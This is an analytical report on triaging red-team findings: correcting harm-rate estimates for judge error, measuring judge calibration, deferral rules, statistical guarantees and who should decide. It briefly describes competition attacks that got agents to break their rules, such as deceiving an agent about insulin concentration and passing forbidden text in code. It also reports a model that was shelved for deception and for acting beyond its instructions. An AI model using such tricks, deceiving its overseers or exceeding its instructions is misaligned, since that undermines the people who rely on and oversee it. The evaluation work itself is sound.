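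A team can get more from the same number of readings by sampling suspicious tests more heavily. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest does this daily. An item's chance of selection rises with its risk score and the number of people who saw it, but every item has some chance. To calculate the overall rate, the company weights each sampled item to cancel out its higher or lower chance of selection.

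Suppose the judge gave 415 of the 9,415 unflagged tests a middling score, and eight of the ten misses are among them. If the team reads 200 of these and 185 of the other 9,000, it will find about four misses on average. A random sample of 385 from all the unflagged tests would find an average of 0.4. In the final estimate, each miss found among the tests with middling scores counts as about two, and each miss found among the rest counts as about 49.

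Pinterest has a language model label its sample, which costs less than a tenth as much as human review, and checks those labels against the majority view of three people. A red team shouldn't have the original judge label its sample, because that judge would probably miss the same things again. Other models can find some of what it missed. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports that the first 20 automated readings together missed 57 of 110 known defects, and that 32 were still undetected after 40 readings with more kinds of auditor. People would have to find those 32.

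The sample is also valid only for the judge that produced it. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) explains that the statistical guarantee requires the team to finalize its filter before it sees the labels. If the team rewrites the judge's instructions to catch the misses it found in the sample and then reports the new miss rate on the same tests, the judge will look better than it is, so the team needs a fresh sample.

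### Working back to the true rate of harm

Once a team knows the judge's error rates, it can estimate the true base rate from the share of tests that the judge flags. The flags consist of real harms that the judge caught and harmless tests that it flagged by mistake:

flag rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the solution in 1978 for medical screening. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in a convenient form:

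base rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the example, the judge flagged 5.85% of the tests. The formula gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 1%, which is correct. Unlike multiplying the flag rate by precision, this method also accounts for harms the judge missed.

When harm is rare, the formula's estimate of the base rate is very sensitive to the false positive rate. If the team wrongly believed that the false positive rate was 5.5%, the formula would give a base rate of 0.4%, and at 6% it would give an impossible negative rate. Suppose the team had measured the false positive rate on 500 harmless tests and found 25 false flags. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.4% to 7.3%, so the base rate could be anything from zero to about 2.8%.

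*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem with real data. In an East African study, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the test's errors reduced the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Much of that uncertainty came from the false positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 women without HIV.

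In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide a confidence interval for AI judges that includes this uncertainty. They recommend labelling a few tests of each kind first, then using the remaining labels where they would narrow the interval most. When only 1% of tests show harm, nearly all of those remaining labels should go to harmless tests, because the false positive rate causes most of the uncertainty.

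As with precision, the error rates must come from the system under test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on university-level questions and found a case where using one model's error rates for both gave a confident answer in the wrong direction. The correction is also unstable when the judge flags harmful and harmless tests at nearly the same rate, because the denominator is then close to zero.

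No formula can correct for a judge that never flags anything. Zhang and colleagues point out that a flag rate of zero contains no information about how much harm there is. The team then has to rely on people reading a sample.

### Severe harms with tiny probabilities

Suppose a judge flags a reply that might help someone make a biological weapon, and the team puts the chance of real harm at one in 100,000. If h is 80%, a $50 review is worth its cost when L exceeds $6.25 million. Someone who imagines a contained incident costing $1 million would dismiss the finding, while someone who imagines an epidemic costing $1 billion would expect the review to save $8,000. Neither has records to show which estimate is right, and the probability is just as much of a guess.

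Doctors may act on a doubtful diagnosis when the stakes are high. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* gives the example of malaria, which they may treat even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly. Doctors have extensive records of what malaria does to patients, yet even in medicine there is no agreed way to set how probable a disease must be before they treat it, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*.

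One alternative is a fixed rule, such as having a specialist read every flag about biological weapons, whatever its score. Its main advantage is that nobody has to estimate L for each finding. Otherwise, a manager who wants to release a system on Friday could choose a low estimate that nobody could prove wrong. The cost is also easy to predict. If 30 of the 585 flags are about biological weapons and a specialist charges $500 for each, the rule costs $15,000.

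The case against fixed rules is that they take reviewers away from other findings and may not fit unforeseen cases. If the judge flags every question about vaccines, the specialist's queue fills up with harmless material and a real warning is easier to miss.

A case outside red teaming shows how a fixed condition can fail. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers examined it. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" of violence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that police allege the account's owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026.

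OpenAI responded by making its conditions for police referral more flexible. O'Leary explained that a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT even when there is a risk of imminent violence. He said the company would refer the same account to the police under its new criteria. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, blames Parliament for not setting a clear legal framework for what AI companies must do when they detect potentially dangerous behaviour.

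This case looks easier in hindsight than it was, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone. The company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Each mistaken referral exposes someone's private conversations to the police. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, describes the resulting dispute over whether a company's duty to report threats outweighs its duty of confidentiality.

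A person did review the account, so the case is weak evidence against fixed rules about what people must read. It is better evidence against rigid conditions for acting on what they find. For red-team findings, a fixed rule for review seems sensible in a few narrow categories where one harm could be catastrophic, because an unnecessary review wastes only time and money. Any action after the review should depend on the evidence.

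A team that adopts such a rule can't easily use its results to decide when to drop it. If a specialist reads 200 flags about biological weapons and finds no real harm, the true rate of harm among such flags is probably below 1.5%. That limit is still 1,500 times the team's first guess of one in 100,000.

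## Can a judge recognise the cases it should hand over?

The triage rule requires an estimate of how likely each finding is to be real, but a judge's measured precision gives only one figure for a whole batch of flags. If the judge's confidence showed which verdicts were probably wrong, software could act on the reliable ones and send the rest to people. Confidence does show this to some extent, but it is much less reliable on new attacks and new models, which make up much of what red teams test.

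### Measuring doubt

The simplest measure is stated confidence, where the instructions ask the judge for a number from 0 to 100 along with its verdict.

A judge's confidence can be calculated from its token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If a judge must answer "safe" or "unsafe", and it gives "unsafe" 60%, "safe" 20% and other tokens the remaining 20%, its confidence in "unsafe" is 60 / (60 + 20), or 75%. Some suppliers don't release these probabilities.

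Repeated sampling runs the judge several times and counts how often it gives the same verdict. This works with any model but takes several times as much compute, and a judge with a consistent bias will look certain. Disagreement between different judges is another sign of doubt.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, introduced simulated annotators. The judge is shown a few cases that one person labelled and predicts how that person would label a new one. The software repeats this with other people's labels, usually for up to five people, and averages the probabilities, so confidence is low if the predictions disagree.

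To compare such measures, researchers check their calibration. A judge is well calibrated if about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right. The expected calibration error sorts verdicts into bands by confidence and averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of verdicts in band m, and N is the total. Suppose a judge gives 80 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives 20 with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. The error is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 0, or 12 percentage points.

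Good calibration isn't enough for triage. A judge that is right 75% of the time and always reports 75% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help choose which cases to hand over. The last column below shows the chance that a random correct verdict has higher confidence than a random wrong one. A score of 50% is no better than guessing which verdict is correct. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, choosing the better of two chatbot answers.

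| Measure | Calibration error | Correct verdict ranked above wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 21.5% | 55% |
| Token probability | 21.7% | 64% |
| Simulated annotators, random labels | 11.3% | 71% |
| Simulated annotators, real labels | 9.5% | 72% |

Stated confidence was little better than guessing. Simulated annotators did best, but most of the gain remained when the researchers replaced the people's labels with random ones. Averaging over several prompts seems to matter more here than imitating particular people. Real labels helped more on a second task, judging summaries, where they lowered the calibration error from 7.9% to 3.9%.

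### How well calibrated are safety classifiers?

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine safety classifiers on 12 datasets, using token probabilities to measure confidence. Researchers usually consider a calibration error above 10% poor, and every classifier's average was higher. The lowest average error on model answers was 11.4%, from MD-Judge. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. A rule that handed over only verdicts below 90% confidence would have kept most of those verdicts, including confident mistakes, from human owners.

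On disguised attack prompts, WildGuard had a calibration error of 34.9%, although its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 92.8%. Most of that error must come from correct verdicts that WildGuard gave with too little confidence. At that F1 score, at most about 13% of its verdicts can be wrong, so overconfidence can add at most 13 points and underconfidence must add at least 21. Underconfidence fills the review queue with cases the classifier got right, rather than letting its mistakes through as overconfidence does.

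A red-team judge usually rates answers, and calibration under attack was generally better for answers than for prompts. But it varied with the model that produced the answers. WildGuard's calibration error ranged from 9.2% on answers from a Qwen model to 37.3% on answers from Koala, an older chatbot. A team testing a new model therefore can't assume that 90% confidence means the same thing as it did for the previous model.

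A judge's confidence may also reflect the wrong part of the record. Liu and colleagues replaced some answers with a blank space, which can't harm anyone. Llama Guard 3 was evidently reacting to the request, because it gave the blank an average 63% chance of being safe after a harmless request but only 16% after a harmful one.

A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the scores behind the token probabilities by a number T. A T above 1 moves confidence towards 50%, so a T of 2 turns 98% into about 88%. With one T for all datasets, temperature scaling lowered one HarmBench classifier's average error on answers from 17.8% to 14.6%, but raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%. Temperature scaling also leaves yes-or-no verdicts in the same order of confidence, so a team that can review only the 50 most doubtful cases would get the same 50 with or without it.

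Newer classifiers are not clearly better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average calibration error of 8.75% for its own classifier, LLaDA-Guard. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate classifiers in that comparison, but their confidence was less reliable. The paper also counts wrong verdicts given with over 90% confidence. This count is more useful for triage because a confidence cut-off would miss those mistakes.

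*Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on prompt-injection detectors, points out that a low average calibration error can hide confident mistakes. Suppose ten of 1,000 answers come from a new attack, all ten are harmful, and the judge is 99% sure that each is harmless. The judge misses all ten, but they add at most about one percentage point to its calibration error.

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) found no statistically significant correlation (0.31) between a classifier's average confidence and its agreement with human checks across 12 tested models. Agreement was lowest on the models that attacks broke most often. The comparison used averages for each model, with about 80 checked replies per model, so low confidence may still have indicated which replies were doubtful within a single model.

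Combining several signals can help. *LLM Performance Predictors* trained a small second model to predict when a content moderation model was wrong. The second model used token probabilities, stated confidence and two extra answers the moderator could give, "inconclusive evidence" and "inconclusive definition". When GPT-4o-mini moderated text, trusting all of its roughly 900 verdicts would have cost an estimated $127. The best single signal sent 331 verdicts to people, at an estimated cost of $132. The combined predictor sent 148, at an estimated cost of $38.

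The gains were less consistent on videos. With one Qwen model as moderator, the combined predictor cost $47, compared with $42 for trusting every verdict. Asking moderators to reason step by step raised their confidence without improving calibration.

For red teams, the extra answers may be more useful than the score. In the group e-mail case, the record looks like routine internal mail, so a judge could be 99% confident that nothing went wrong. Asking whether the record shows who belongs to the group would reveal that this information is missing. A simple program could also refer a case to a human owner whenever an e-mail went to a group whose membership is missing from the record, however confident the judge was.

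### The reject option and learning to defer

The basic rule for handing cases over is the reject option, which Chow studied in 1970. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) explains that this rule assigns a fixed penalty c to each case handed over. If the penalty for a mistake is 1, the classifier should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c.

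This rule needs well-calibrated confidence, and it doesn't account for whether the person receiving the case would do better. Learning to defer adds a model of the person. If mistakes by the judge and the person are equally harmful and review uses no resources, the case should go to whoever is more likely to be right.

A judge with a 70% chance of being right about a chemical recipe should keep the case if the only available reviewer has no training in chemistry and a 55% chance of being right. A judge that is 90% likely to be right about whether contractors may read a document should hand the case to an owner who is 99% likely to be right, perhaps because the owner knows of an agreement that the record doesn't mention. Mozannar and Sontag allow for such private information, but the software still has to learn in which cases that information would help.

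One method gives the classifier an extra output, "defer", and trains it on examples that include both the correct answer and the expert's answer. Training favours deferral where the expert tends to be right, so the classifier can concentrate on cases where the expert is weak. In one test on photographs, a simulated person was right about 95.2% of the time. The classifier kept 52% of the photographs and got 99.2% of those right, and the combined accuracy was 96.3%. Training separate estimates of the classifier's and the person's accuracy, then comparing them to decide which should answer, gave 95.1%, no better than the person alone.

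Deferral can also concentrate errors on one group. In one test, a classifier's false positive rate was about 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. Letting it defer to a simulated expert, by comparing confidence, widened the combined system's gap to about 45 points, even though the expert had almost no gap of its own. A red team should therefore remeasure errors by category after it starts handing cases over.

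These tests used simulated experts, and real reviewers are less predictable. To estimate reviewers' accuracy, a team would need their verdicts on cases with known answers, such as planted test cases. A rule that sends reviewers many more cases could also make that estimate out of date.

### Choosing a cut-off with a guarantee

Neither of these rules guarantees a particular error rate. *Trust or Escalate* lets the team choose how often accepted verdicts must agree with people, then finds a confidence cut-off that meets the target:

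1. People label a few hundred cases, and the cheapest judge gives a verdict and a confidence for each.
2. The software starts with a cut-off near 100%. It counts the judge's disagreements with people above the cut-off and calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate.
3. It lowers the cut-off in steps and keeps the last one before the upper limit exceeds the target.
4. It repeats the procedure for a stronger judge, using only the labelled cases that fell below the first judge's cut-off.
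5. On new cases, the first judge that is confident enough decides. If none is, the system abstains, and a person can take the case.

Suppose the team accepts 10% disagreement and a 10% chance that the guarantee fails. At one cut-off, the judge disagrees with people on 12 of 200 cases (6%). The upper limit is about 8.8%, so this cut-off passes. At a lower cut-off, the judge disagrees on 27 of 300 cases (9%). The upper limit is now about 11.5%, which is above 10%, so the software keeps the previous cut-off.

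The researchers tested this on pairs of chatbot answers from the website Chatbot Arena. They used 500 labelled cases, a target of 85% agreement, and 1,000 random divisions of the data into labelled and new cases.

| Method | Cases decided | Runs that met the 85% target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| Accept GPT-4 at 85% confidence or more | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Choose GPT-4's cut-off by its raw error on the labelled cases | 60.9% | 54.4% |
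| *Trust or Escalate*, three judges | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The second row shows how badly a cut-off can fail if a team trusts confidence without checking it. In the third row, a cut-off that met the target on the labelled cases met it on new ones only about half the time. The full method achieved its guaranteed 90% reliability but left 37% of cases undecided. Two weaker models, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, made more than four-fifths of its decisions.

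People may also find the cases that judges hand over difficult. In a separate check with a 90% target, human labellers agreed with the majority label 90% of the time on cases the judges decided and 82% of the time on cases the judges passed over.

To apply this method to harm, a red team needs a guarantee about missed harms rather than overall agreement. When harm is rare, a judge that calls everything harmless would meet an 85% agreement target while missing every harm.

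Later papers develop the idea without removing this problem. *SCOPE* (2026) limits the error rate among accepted verdicts. To reduce position bias, it also shows the judge the two answers in both orders and combines the resulting preferences. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) produces a shortlist that probably contains the answer people prefer, then picks an answer from it only if it can certify the choice. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) notes that a cut-off chosen by hand, or simply tuned on a validation set, gives no formal guarantee.

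### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control chooses a cut-off that keeps an average error below a limit. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents that operate phones. Before each tap or typed entry, a model called the Guardian scores the action's risk from 0 to 1. The phone carries out actions that score at or below the cut-off. A second model examines the others and can ask the user, tell the agent to reconsider or stop the task.

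With n labelled actions and an error budget α, the method picks the highest cut-off for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where k is the number of labelled actions that were harmful but would have gone ahead. The extra 1 on top allows for the worst case, in which the next action is also harmful and goes ahead. If the next action comes from the same source as the labelled ones, any of the n + 1 actions was equally likely to be the new one. Its average chance of being a harmful action that goes ahead is therefore at most α.

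For 1,075 actions and a 5% budget, k can be at most 52. In *CORA*'s main test, the method set the cut-off at 0.952. About 90% of actions went ahead, and harmful ones that went ahead made up 2.42% of the total. In a test of the second model at the same cut-off, the reported figure was 5.67%, above the 5% budget. More actions went ahead in that test, so the second model may have released some that the Guardian had stopped, and the guarantee covers only the Guardian's cut-off.

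The budget also limits harmful actions as a share of all proposed actions, including those the system stops. On the harmful half of the paper's benchmark, harmful steps that went ahead made up 4.37% of all steps but 5.34% of the steps that went ahead. The paper says a 1% budget keeps harm to 1% of autonomous actions, but its formula doesn't guarantee this.

This matters even more in triage, where the equivalent error is closing a harmful test without review. If 1% of tests are harmful, a 5% budget would let software close all of them. To close at most a tenth of the harmful tests on average, the budget would have to be 0.1% of all tests. The formula then requires at least 999 labelled tests, and with exactly 999, the cut-off must not close any of the harmful ones among them.

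The guarantee holds on average over many possible labelled samples, so one unlucky sample can produce a cut-off that exceeds the budget. *Trust or Escalate* gives a stronger guarantee, which limits the chance that the team's own sample has produced such a cut-off.

Both methods depend on the labels. *CORA*'s benchmark includes an automated judge for scoring large tests, which is instructed to answer "no" when evidence is insufficient for two of the three kinds of harm. If a team calibrated a cut-off on labels like these, undecidable cases would count as safe under the guarantee.

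### How many labelled cases a guarantee needs

The number of labels depends on what the team wants to prove. The calculation is the same as for clean test runs. To show with 95% confidence that a judge's error rate is below 1%, the team needs enough cases that a judge with a 1% error rate would have at most a 5% chance of getting them all right:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299

The judge must get all 299 cases right. If the plan allows one error, it needs 473 cases, and if it allows two, it needs 628.

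Missed harms are usually the errors that matter most to a red team, so those 299 cases must all be real harms. If harm occurs in 1% of tests, people would have to label about 29,900 tests to find that many.

| Miss rate to rule out | Real harms needed, with no misses | Tests to label if 1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 14 | 1,400 |
| 10% or more | 29 | 2,900 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 5,900 |
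| 1% or more | 299 | 29,900 |

At $50 and half an hour per test, the tests in the last row would cost about $1.5 million and take nearly 15,000 hours. Even a judge that missed one harm in 1,000 would fail this check about a quarter of the time. Cases the judge hands over don't count as misses, so handing over more makes the check easier to pass but gives people more to read.

Labelling 299 of the tests that the judge cleared can show that fewer than 1% of its "no harm" verdicts are wrong, but this is nearly worthless as evidence of how many harms it misses. In the earlier example of 10,000 tests, the judge missed a tenth of all the harms, yet only about 0.1% of the tests it cleared were harmful.

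Building 299 harmful cases on purpose takes less work, but they may be easier to recognise than harms from real attacks. Collecting harms that the judge flagged in earlier campaigns is worse, because it leaves out every harm the judge missed. Sampling suspicious tests more heavily, as Pinterest does, is better, but the 299-case calculation no longer applies directly.

### When new tests differ from the labelled ones

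All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* identifies three ways red teaming breaks this assumption. A new attack can produce strangely worded answers, a new model can write in a different style, and a new category of harm can be harder to judge. These changes can also interact, so a judge that handles a new attack on one model may fail when the same attack is used on another.

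The harmless cases can change too. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a cut-off set on curated harmless prompts may produce a different false positive rate on real users' messages. Changes can also build up slowly, and *Confidently Wrong* cites studies in which deployed filters missed more attacks over months as the attacks evolved.

The guarantees sometimes still hold when the data changes. When *Trust or Escalate* set its cut-offs on answers from one group of models and tested them on answers from another, it still met its targets in more than 90% of runs. At the 85% target, the share of cases decided fell from 63% to 55%. But both sets of answers came from the same website, and nobody had written them to fool a judge.

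*Conf-Guard* (2026), which detects jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, is closer to red teaming. It set the cut-off using ten attack strategies and tested it on three others. The guarantee sometimes failed, for example with one of the underlying classifiers, but the method was otherwise fairly robust. Three unseen strategies are too few to show how well it would work against an attacker who studied the detector.

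Frequent relabelling is the most direct remedy. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* recommends that people check at least 10% of replies in any safety test of small models, sampled by model and by the classifier's confidence. For a campaign of 10,000 tests, that means 1,000 checks, or $50,000 at the earlier price. If 1% of tests were harmful, a purely random sample of that size would contain about ten harmful ones. Even if the judge caught all ten, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. Relabelling on this scale can therefore reveal a serious failure quickly, but it can't support a strict guarantee that has to be renewed each month.

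**Separate cut-offs for each category** stop good results on easy harms from hiding bad results on hard ones. An overall miss rate of 1% is much less reassuring if all the misses are fake medical advice. But each category needs its own labels. Certifying a miss rate below 1% in each of ten categories would take 2,990 real harms in total, or about 299,000 tests at a base rate of 1%. A team could instead set separate cut-offs only for its largest categories and have people review every flag in the small ones.

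Weighting the labelled cases can correct for a change in the mixture. If e-mail tasks made up 10% of the labelled cases but make up 30% of the new campaign, each labelled e-mail case counts three times as much. *CORA* includes a version of this for changes in apps, devices and languages, but does not claim that it always restores the original guarantee. Weighting also assumes that the e-mail tasks themselves haven't changed, so it won't help if attackers have found a new way to disguise a leak.

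A new attack has no labelled cases to reweight. Until people label some of its results, a team has no measurements to justify closing them automatically, however confident the judge is.

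## Who should make the final decision?

Wherever a team sets its judge's cut-off, some findings will still be in doubt after every check the team can run, and somebody has to decide what the company does about them. This requires judging from the evidence whether the harm is real, and weighing what the company stands to gain and lose to decide whether it should accept the risk. One person rarely suits both tasks, because the people who know most about the evidence often have no authority over the product.

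### Five candidates

The table compares the candidates in broad terms.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Incentive | Authority | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The test record and anything it can inspect | No stake in the result, but it may share errors with other models | Whatever the company gives it | None, so the person who set its cut-off must answer for it |
| Red team | How the attack worked and how to repeat it | Credit for finding faults | Can confirm or reopen findings, but seldom change the product | For the quality of its findings |
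| Owner | The system's purpose, users and contracts, and the cost of a fix | Usually wants to release the system | Can fix, restrict or release it | For harm the system causes |
| Independent safety team | Standards and past cases across products | Blame for harm, little credit for a punctual launch | Advice or a veto, depending on the company | To the company's leaders |
| Outside body | Specialist or secret information, and sometimes other companies' cases | Little or no stake in sales | Only what a law or contract provides | To a government, a court or the public |

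The automated judge should make the final decision when a human review would cost more than it saves on average. In the earlier campaign of 10,000 tests, reviewing a flag would cost $50 and save only about $37 on average if the harm cost $300. Software can close such findings in seconds and leave a record of each. But the estimate of harm has to include every time the fault might recur, because an agent that handles 100,000 tasks a day might repeat a trivial fault, such as a rude reply, thousands of times.

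The red team is well placed to decide questions of fact when the evidence is in the record or the test environment, because it can run the attack again. It knows less about who is allowed to see which document. Its managers may also measure its success by the number of faults it finds, which would give it a reason to count doubtful ones.

The best argument for letting the owner decide is that someone must weigh the harm against the system's benefits, and the owner knows both and can order a fix. The objection is that someone who wants to release a product should not be the one to clear it. 3CX, for example, dismissed a true warning about its own app. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, quotes Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, who complains that only people who profit from AI companies examine the companies' safety systems.

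This objection is convincing for questions of fact and severity. It is weaker when everyone agrees on the facts and only has to decide whether to accept a small risk, since people unaffected by a delay may refuse too often. A reasonable compromise is to let the owner decide alone that "the leak is real, and we accept the risk until March", but to require agreement from somebody with no stake in the release date before the owner can conclude that "there was no leak".

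An independent safety team can provide that agreement. It can also apply one standard to every product, so the same leak isn't rated critical in one department and minor in another. Its members still work for the company, though, and their independence means little if the product's manager decides their pay or can ignore their advice without giving a reason.

The case for letting an outside body make the final decision is strongest when it knows something the company can't, as the US nuclear agency did when it helped test Anthropic's classifier. An outside body also suits disputes in which every insider has a stake in the outcome. But outsiders are slow and expensive for routine findings, and they depend on the company for evidence unless a law lets them demand it.

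### An appeals system that corrected one kind of mistake

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public competition with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules. The judges accepted more than 62,000 of these attempts.

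Judging had up to three stages:

1. A program, three language models or both ruled on the submission. A program might check whether the agent had written to another user's record. The three models read the whole conversation with the criteria for success, and the majority decided.
2. An entrant whose attack failed could appeal to a stronger reasoning model, a limited number of times a day.
3. If that appeal failed too, the entrant could ask for a person, and UK AISI staff made the final ruling.

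Gray Swan promised on its rules page, *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, that experts from the UK institute and its US counterpart would calibrate the automated judges and hear appeals.

The arrangement saved people time, since reading every attempt at five minutes each would have taken 150,000 hours. It also gave the final decision to an institute that sold none of the tested models. This was useful because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had models among the targets and helped pay for the prizes.

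But entrants had a reason to report only the attacks that the judges had wrongly rejected. Part of the prize money was divided among all successful attacks, at $5 each if there were 3,000, so entrants could earn money by appealing a wrong rejection but would lose money by reporting that their own attack had been wrongly accepted.

The organisers found wrongly accepted attacks only when they read some of the submissions themselves. In one scenario, the agent was not allowed to speak French, and an entrant got it to repeat "week-end", a word French shares with English, 100 times. In another, an attack counted only if the agent knowingly overcharged for insulin. An entrant told it the insulin was ten times as concentrated, so the agent treated ten times the price as fair. Other entrants supplied forbidden text, such as song lyrics, in code and had the agent return it.

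The paper doesn't report the rate of these errors or how many appeals succeeded, but an invented example shows the effect of appeals. Suppose 1,000 attacks include 100 real successes, and the judges accept 90 of those and 20 failures. If appeals recover eight of the ten missed successes, recall rises from 90% to 98%. Precision rises only from 82% to 83%, because nobody appeals the 20 failures that the judges accepted.

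Inside a company, by contrast, appeals usually come from the product team, which will dispute flags against its system but has no reason to dispute a ruling of "no harm". If its appeals remove 16 of the 20 false flags, precision rises to 96%, but recall stays at 90%. The red team therefore needs a right to appeal dismissals, and someone still has to check a sample of the verdicts that neither side disputes. In the competition, checking a random sample of 400 accepted attacks at five minutes each would have taken about 33 hours and estimated the share of false ones to within about five percentage points.

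For the paper's later experiments, the organisers used a judge with stricter instructions. They told it to exclude attacks that supply the forbidden content or deceive the agent about what it is doing, and to give a lower score when unsure. Lowering the score makes sense for building a collection of reliable attacks, but in triage it would be a mistake because it would treat findings the judge cannot assess as harmless.

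### When an operator changes a verdict

The people running a red-team campaign can also correct the judge without waiting for an appeal. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a platform from the security company Dreadnode that lets its operators do this. The software first rates each finding by its type of harm and the judge's score. For instance, a leaked password is critical at a score of 0.9 or more and one level lower at 0.7.

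An operator can reclassify a finding as a jailbreak, a partial success, a refusal or an error, change its severity and record the reason. The software then recalculates every total and keeps an audit trail. The designers wanted this because an automated judge may, for example, count an answer as a full jailbreak when the model only partly complied.

The paper's case study shows how much depends on these categories. The platform ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout and reported a success rate of 85%. Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and judged the answers. The rates below come from the paper's counts.

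| What counts as a success | Attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full jailbreaks | 401 | 59.5% |
| Full jailbreaks and partial successes | 421 | 62.5% |
| Everything listed as a finding | 573 | 85.0% |

The 85% appears to include 152 attacks that the platform itself recorded as refusals, since only 421 of the 573 findings were full or partial successes. An owner who read only the headline would think the model had failed far more often than an owner who saw the first row would.

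Recalculation is useful because correcting a verdict does little good if the total still includes the old one. But the recalculated figures reflect what Dheekonda and colleagues call "expert-reviewed ground truth" only for findings an expert has reviewed. If operators check only the 401 jailbreaks and change 40 of them to refusals, the rate for full jailbreaks falls to 53.6%. That rate still omits any real jailbreaks among the 253 recorded refusals.

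Anyone who can reclassify findings can also improve a score before a release. The audit trail makes this easier to detect but doesn't prevent it. A company could require a second person's agreement before anyone downgrades a critical finding, and show the owner the totals from before and after the review. A large gap between the two totals might mean that the judge is poor or that the reviewers are too lenient, and reading a sample of the changed findings would show which.

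### How OpenAI assigns the decision

OpenAI's published documents describe decisions about whole models more fully than decisions about single findings. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers severe risks, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. If the remaining risk is too high, the company does not deploy the model without further safeguards. If it accepts the risk, it records its reasoning and the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate that reasoning.

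Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company's leaders make the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees them. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, as do outside experts where available. In this report's terms, the leaders are the owner, and the safety group advises without a veto.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* also has a default for missing evidence. OpenAI says it has treated models as having reached a dangerous capability level when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. In August 2026, the company had only preliminary evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites this evidence as one reason for strengthening safeguards.

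A month later, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October 2026, confirming on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

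The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that safety tests can stop a release at OpenAI. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, so cancelling was a real sacrifice. The decision was probably easier because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and two other models that same month. One cancelled launch is also weak evidence of how often leaders overrule a warning, because the public seldom hears about those cases.

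On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI proposed moving the burden of proof to an earlier stage. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Under such a rule, training would stop if the developer did not produce the documentation. OpenAI describes full safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence about risk, as an aspiration.

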